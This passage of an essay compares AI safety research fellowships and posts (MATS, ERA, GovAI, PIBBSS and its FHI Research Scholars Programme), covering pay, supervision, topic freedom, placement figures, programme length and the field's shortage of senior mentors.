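| Pay | From £32,236 a year (senior grade, 2019) | $19,200, plus housing, food and $24,000 of computing | £12,000 | £10,000 | $3,000 a month (2022) |
| Cohort | 9, then 10 | About 120 (summer 2026) | About 20 (Washington) | 30 to 35 | 20 (2022) |
| Who chooses the topic | Scholar | Mentor or fellow, depending on the mentor | Fellow, with a supervisor's advice | Fellow, with a research manager's help | Fellow and organisers, then a mentor |
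| Who supervises | Advisor, project supervisors and a board the scholar picked | Mentor and research manager | Supervisor and research managers | Mentor and research manager | Mentor |
| Expected output | One "tangibly useful" major project | Research plan and a talk | Report, article, op-ed or blog post | Talk and a written piece | Research project |
| Placements (organisations' own figures) | Plans of 8 of the first 10 leavers | 75% of pre-2026 alumni in the field | Names employers | Names alumni and employers | Names employers |

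### How much choice fellows have

At MATS, fellows' freedom to choose their research depends on the mentor. MATS's *Autumn 2026* lists "streams", each led by one or more mentors with their own research agenda. The mentors of a stream on cybersecurity benchmarks assign the direction and let fellows decide how to pursue it. Researchers at Anthropic pitch projects in the first week, and fellows try some out before saying which they prefer. One biosecurity mentor lets fellows propose almost anything in or near the subject that the mentor considers useful and feasible. A fellow may therefore have nearly as much say as an FHI scholar or very little, depending largely on which stream they choose to apply to.

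GovAI's fellows spend their first two weeks exploring the field before settling on a proposal. ERA discusses each fellow's goals and early ideas, then finds a suitable mentor. PIBBSS does not expect applicants to have a project in mind and develops one with them during the interviews.

All these choices are within AI or, for some MATS fellows, biosecurity. FHI allowed bigger changes of subject, such as Jan Kulveit's move from AI to the pandemic. Someone who decided halfway through a GovAI fellowship that nuclear war was more important would probably have to finish the AI project first.

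### Placement figures

MATS's 75 per cent covers alumni working in "AI alignment, transparency, and security". In an earlier notice, for summer 2026, MATS put the share working in AI safety and security at about 80 per cent. The drop may mean that a smaller share of alumni stay in the field, or only that MATS counted differently or that more of its alumni were recent and still looking for work.

Chris Clay examined more than 600 profiles of participants and alumni from nine fellowships, including these four, for *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* He found that around 80 per cent of alumni were still working in AI safety, but called this result preliminary.

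These figures cannot be used to rank the schemes, because none has a comparison group and the schemes recruit very different people. Many MATS fellows were already trying to enter AI safety, whereas a neuroscientist on PIBBSS has a career to go back to. PIBBSS could therefore change more careers even if it placed a smaller share of its fellows in the field.

### Three months or two years

Short mentored projects let people find out quickly whether they are good at the work. If the match is bad, a MATS fellow has lost three months rather than two years. Fellows meet a mentor for at least an hour a week, submit a research plan halfway through and present their results at the end. Several FHI scholars wanted this kind of guidance.

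A short scheme can also train many more people. MATS placed about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in summer 2026, according to MATS's *Stream–applicant matching*. That cohort was about six times the size of FHI's first two intakes combined.

The later fellowships cost less per person because they are shorter, although their weekly pay is higher. ERA and GovAI both pay about £1,000 a week, while a new senior scholar at FHI earned about £620 a week in 2019. An FHI scholar cost roughly £81,000 a year, or about £162,000 over two years. If an ERA place costs £30,000 including staff, travel and office space, which is only a guess, the same money would pay for five ERA fellows, before allowing for inflation.

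Three months is too short for some projects, such as collecting and checking the long-range forecasts that Michael Aird wanted to study. Ordinary projects often overrun too. In the 2025 alumni survey by MATS, only about a third of respondents from the two most recent cohorts had published anything, compared with three-quarters of those from the cohort before. The groups were small, but the difference fits with papers taking months to finish after a fellowship ends.

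MATS deals with this by offering extensions of six to twelve months, and in recent cohorts it accepted roughly 80 per cent of fellows who applied. The stipend was $7,680 a month when MATS advertised its autumn 2026 cohort. A fellow who gets the full extension spends well over a year on research, so the gap between MATS and FHI's programme is smaller than it appears in the table.

The advantage of extending funding in stages is that MATS sees people work for at least ten weeks before it commits to another year, whereas FHI committed to two years on the strength of an application. The drawback is that fellows have to look promising within those ten weeks, which favours projects that produce something early. A mentor may not be able to tell that soon whether a project has stalled or is just slow.

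Some people extend their training by taking several short posts. Clay found that over 10 per cent of fellows did another fellowship afterwards. One graduate featured in ERA's *Alumni outcomes* went on to a research post at GovAI and then a job on AI governance at Microsoft. Moving between schemes lets people change direction, as FHI's programme did. But each move means another application, perhaps another visa, and a new supervisor who has to get to know their work.

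### Splitting supervision at ERA

ERA divided supervision more simply than FHI had. In 2023, its fellowship lasted eight weeks and covered all existential risks. Each fellow had an outside mentor, who advised on the subject, and a research manager on ERA's staff, who tracked the project, helped with obstacles and gave career advice.

ERA's managers spent an estimated 1.5 to 4.5 hours a week on each fellow, including casual conversations, according to its review. Preparation and final feedback brought the estimated total to between 15 and 43 hours per fellow, compared with roughly seven hours of mentoring on FHI's shorter summer fellowship.

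Fellows rated the managers highly, particularly for being proactive and available. Managers gave quick feedback, introduced fellows to other researchers and reassured those who doubted they belonged there. They also made plans more realistic. One of ERA's examples of a bad plan was to "use the existing implementation in the library", when the library had no such implementation.

Most fellows still found it much more valuable to discuss their subject with mentors than with managers. Some complained that the managers were too junior, and one felt that a manager was not very invested in the project, apparently because the two saw the world differently. Others suggested more meetings with the mentor and manager together. A manager's usefulness seemed to depend on how available the mentor was, how well the manager knew the field and how much help the fellow needed.

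ERA based these findings on an anonymous survey that most fellows answered, and warned that critical fellows may have been less likely to reply. The review therefore probably makes the managers look somewhat better than they were. It still suggests that a good manager can make up for a lack of structure, but only partly for a lack of expertise, and FHI's scholars had complained of both.

Neither role dealt fully with a third difficulty, learning how to do this kind of research. In a separate account of the 2023 events, ERA reported that fellows scored their gain in knowledge at 8.4 out of 10 but their gain in research skills at 7.1. Its organisers had tried to teach methods but thought they had been rather unsuccessful. A technical AI project and a study of treaties need different skills, and ERA saw a general lack of training in what good methods for existential risk research look like.

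ERA's list of speakers that year also gives the later employer of two FHI scholars, Michael Aird and Ashwin Acharya. Both taught at the fellowship while working at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation. This raises the number of named scholars known to have stayed in the field from five to seven.

ERA has since lengthened the fellowship to ten weeks and narrowed it to AI, with tracks for technical safety, governance and the technical side of governance. It now says that its research managers are active researchers and that many have been or may become ERA mentors. This would address the complaint about junior managers.

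ERA gave two main reasons for focusing on AI. Its office housed other AI safety projects, which made it easier to find mentors and managers with the right expertise. Its alumni in AI had also done well, and four of the six alumni it profiled were still working on AI safety. Six selected profiles are weak evidence, and ERA acknowledged that they showed little about fellows in other fields. The first reason is stronger, because a scheme that covers every existential risk needs experts on all of them, and FHI also found this hard to provide.

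The narrower subject does not seem to have limited ERA's growth. ERA ran one fellowship in 2025 and now runs more than five programmes a year, including one on AI and biosecurity.

### Bringing in other disciplines at PIBBSS

PIBBSS wants its fellows to draw on their original fields, whereas FHI let scholars leave theirs behind. A biologist at PIBBSS, for example, might ask whether what she knows about evolution helps to predict which goals an AI system will acquire in training.

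The 2022 fellowship brought together 20 fellows, including philosophers, physicists, neuroscientists, biologists and economists, with 14 mentors. Before it started, the fellows spent six weeks in a reading group on the risks of AI. The organisers judged afterwards that six to ten fellows had made interesting progress on promising research, and that 11 to 15 had gained significant exposure to the field. They believed the fellowship had made a significant difference to 12, mainly because many of them had previously known little or nothing about the subject.

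These are the organisers' own opinions, formed soon after the event. Still, it is easier to believe that a fellowship changed the plans of a biologist who had never considered AI safety than those of someone who had applied to several AI safety fellowships. Of the ten mentors who answered a survey, eight said the fellowship was at least as good a use of their time as the alternative, including six who said it was better.

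The fellows found it hard to turn their ideas into something other researchers could use, which the organisers called perhaps the main thing to improve. Some fellows aimed for academic papers because their careers depended on them, so their ideas took longer to reach people who could criticise them. Others knew too little about machine learning to connect their field with the systems companies were building. A biologist, for example, can draw a plausible comparison between evolution and training, but she has to know how training works to see where the comparison fails.

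Fellows with little research experience struggled more and would have benefited from more structure. PIBBSS said that in future it would be less likely to accept people without graduate-level experience. This is a reason to doubt that an open-ended post suits someone straight from a first degree. It also suggests that interdisciplinary work is easier for people who already know one discipline well.

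PIBBSS planned to push fellows to share unfinished work sooner, to teach more machine learning and to be more careful about accepting people with conflicting academic commitments. It also regretted attracting so few people from law, political theory and similar fields. It is now looking more widely, and its latest call for applicants mentions linguistics, media studies and the humanities.

PIBBSS has also tried a different approach to academics moving into AI alignment. Iliad's *PIBBSS research residency 2026* offered them help writing funding proposals and aimed to secure another 6 to 24 months of funding for their projects. That makes sense for people who can already run a project and mainly need to learn the new subject and find a funder.

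### Longer posts with a free choice of topic

The MATS Residency is the closest current equivalent to FHI's programme in length and freedom. MATS announced it in August 2026, and it is due to begin in early 2027. According to MATS's *A home for long-horizon AI safety research that reduces catastrophic risk*, up to 30 residents a year will pursue their own agendas for 6 to 24 months, on $155,000 to $285,000 a year plus benefits. They can work in London, Berkeley or Washington, and must spend at least a third of their time in an office.

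MATS's *Bridge, Anchor, and Incubation* describes three tracks. Bridge is for experienced people moving into AI safety, and Incubation is for founders of new research agendas or organisations. Anchor, which lasts one or two years, is for people who already know AI safety well and want to work on long projects without becoming managers. MATS presents Anchor as an alternative to a PhD or a postdoc, which FHI's programme could also be, but expects residents to arrive with a serious body of work.

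MATS residents will face more assessment than FHI's scholars did. According to MATS's *How it works*, a panel that includes outside advisors reviews each resident's evidence of progress after each block of research, which typically lasts 12 weeks, although MATS calls these advisors "a resource, not a line of oversight". FHI's scholars picked their own reviewers. The panel may help residents who are stuck, but it could also make them wary of projects with nothing to show for six months.

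GovAI's *Research Scholar* post is closer to FHI's programme in name and in whom it admits. It lasts one year and has no educational requirements, and scholars can do research, advise policymakers or start an organisation. GovAI says some of its most impactful scholars spent most of their time on applied work. Each scholar has a supervisor, a mentor and a research manager, which is more regular guidance than several of FHI's scholars felt they had. Scholars in London typically earn £75,000 to £95,000, well above what FHI paid on Oxford's scale, even after adjusting for inflation.

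The post lasts only a year and GovAI does not renew it, though scholars can apply for other jobs there. GovAI's *Research Fellow* post has a renewable two-year contract, but is open only to people with substantial research experience.

Other organisations have also used the title "Research Scholar". The Institute for Law & AI advertised a one-year Research Scholar post in 2026 for people with expertise in EU law. Reuben (2026) says in *Apply to the Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship 2027*, the call for ERA's winter fellows, that the best fellows can get funded full-time positions of six months or more through ERA's "Research Scholars programme".

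None of these posts gives beginners two salaried years and the freedom to choose a subject outside AI. The longest and freest posts are for people who have already shown they can do research. FHI gave that freedom to people with a first degree, who were the most likely to struggle with it, judging by the evidence from its own scholars and the PIBBSS review. It is therefore reasonable to restrict long posts to experienced people, but newcomers then have less time to discover that they have chosen the wrong subject.

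### What the field is short of now

At least in AI, newcomers have many more ways to get research experience than they did when FHI started its programme. A review of the AI safety job market estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish technical research fellowships in 2026. Many of those fellowships accept fewer than 3 per cent of applicants, so far more people want to enter the field than they admit.

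Employers now have trouble finding people to supervise junior researchers. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and concluded that a lack of senior researchers was holding organisations back. An employer that cannot supervise beginners will hire only the few who need little help, even if it has money for more. MATS also found that AI was making this worse, because as AI systems take over the easier tasks, the useful work left for junior researchers gets harder.

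The review of the job market likewise describes shortages of senior mentors, research managers and experienced operations staff. Its writer had been in the field for only four months and relied heavily on publications from a few organisations, including MATS, so the two sources are not independent. But the organisations' own hiring also suggests such shortages. GovAI recently advertised for research managers in London and Washington, each partly responsible for a fellowship. The Washington manager would look after about ten fellows at a time, which would take 15 to 45 hours a week at the rate ERA recorded.

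Whether employers want generalists depends on what the word means. GovAI says the people most in demand include operations and communications staff, research and programme managers, and those who deal with policymakers. Many organisations would call these generalist jobs, and GovAI now runs a separate fellowship track for them.

There is less evidence of demand for generalist researchers of the kind FHI wanted to train. Reuben says relatively little effort has gone into training researchers who can work on both technical and policy questions. ERA was recruiting for a fellowship that trains such researchers, so it had a reason to stress the need. The job market review reports a similar demand from unpublished data, but its writer was less certain about governance than about any other part of the field, because governance employers publish little about whom they need.

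GovAI's selection criteria are more direct evidence. GovAI looks for fellows who can prioritise between research directions, and for scholars who can evaluate projects by their impact. That is very close to what FHI wanted to teach. But GovAI also requires its scholars to have some expertise relevant to AI governance. It seems to want people with good judgement about what matters who also know a subject well, such as computer security or Chinese politics. Someone who left a two-year programme with broad interests and no specialism would meet only the first of these requirements.

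A new programme on FHI's model would also have to compete for supervisors. If a personal advisor's fortnightly meetings lasted an hour, each FHI scholar needed about 52 hours of an advisor's time over two years. That is more than the minimum mentoring time for four MATS fellows on a 12-week programme. But FHI's scholars practised supervising others on its summer fellowship, and people who have spent two years running their own projects are probably closer to being able to mentor than people who have spent three months on a mentor's project.
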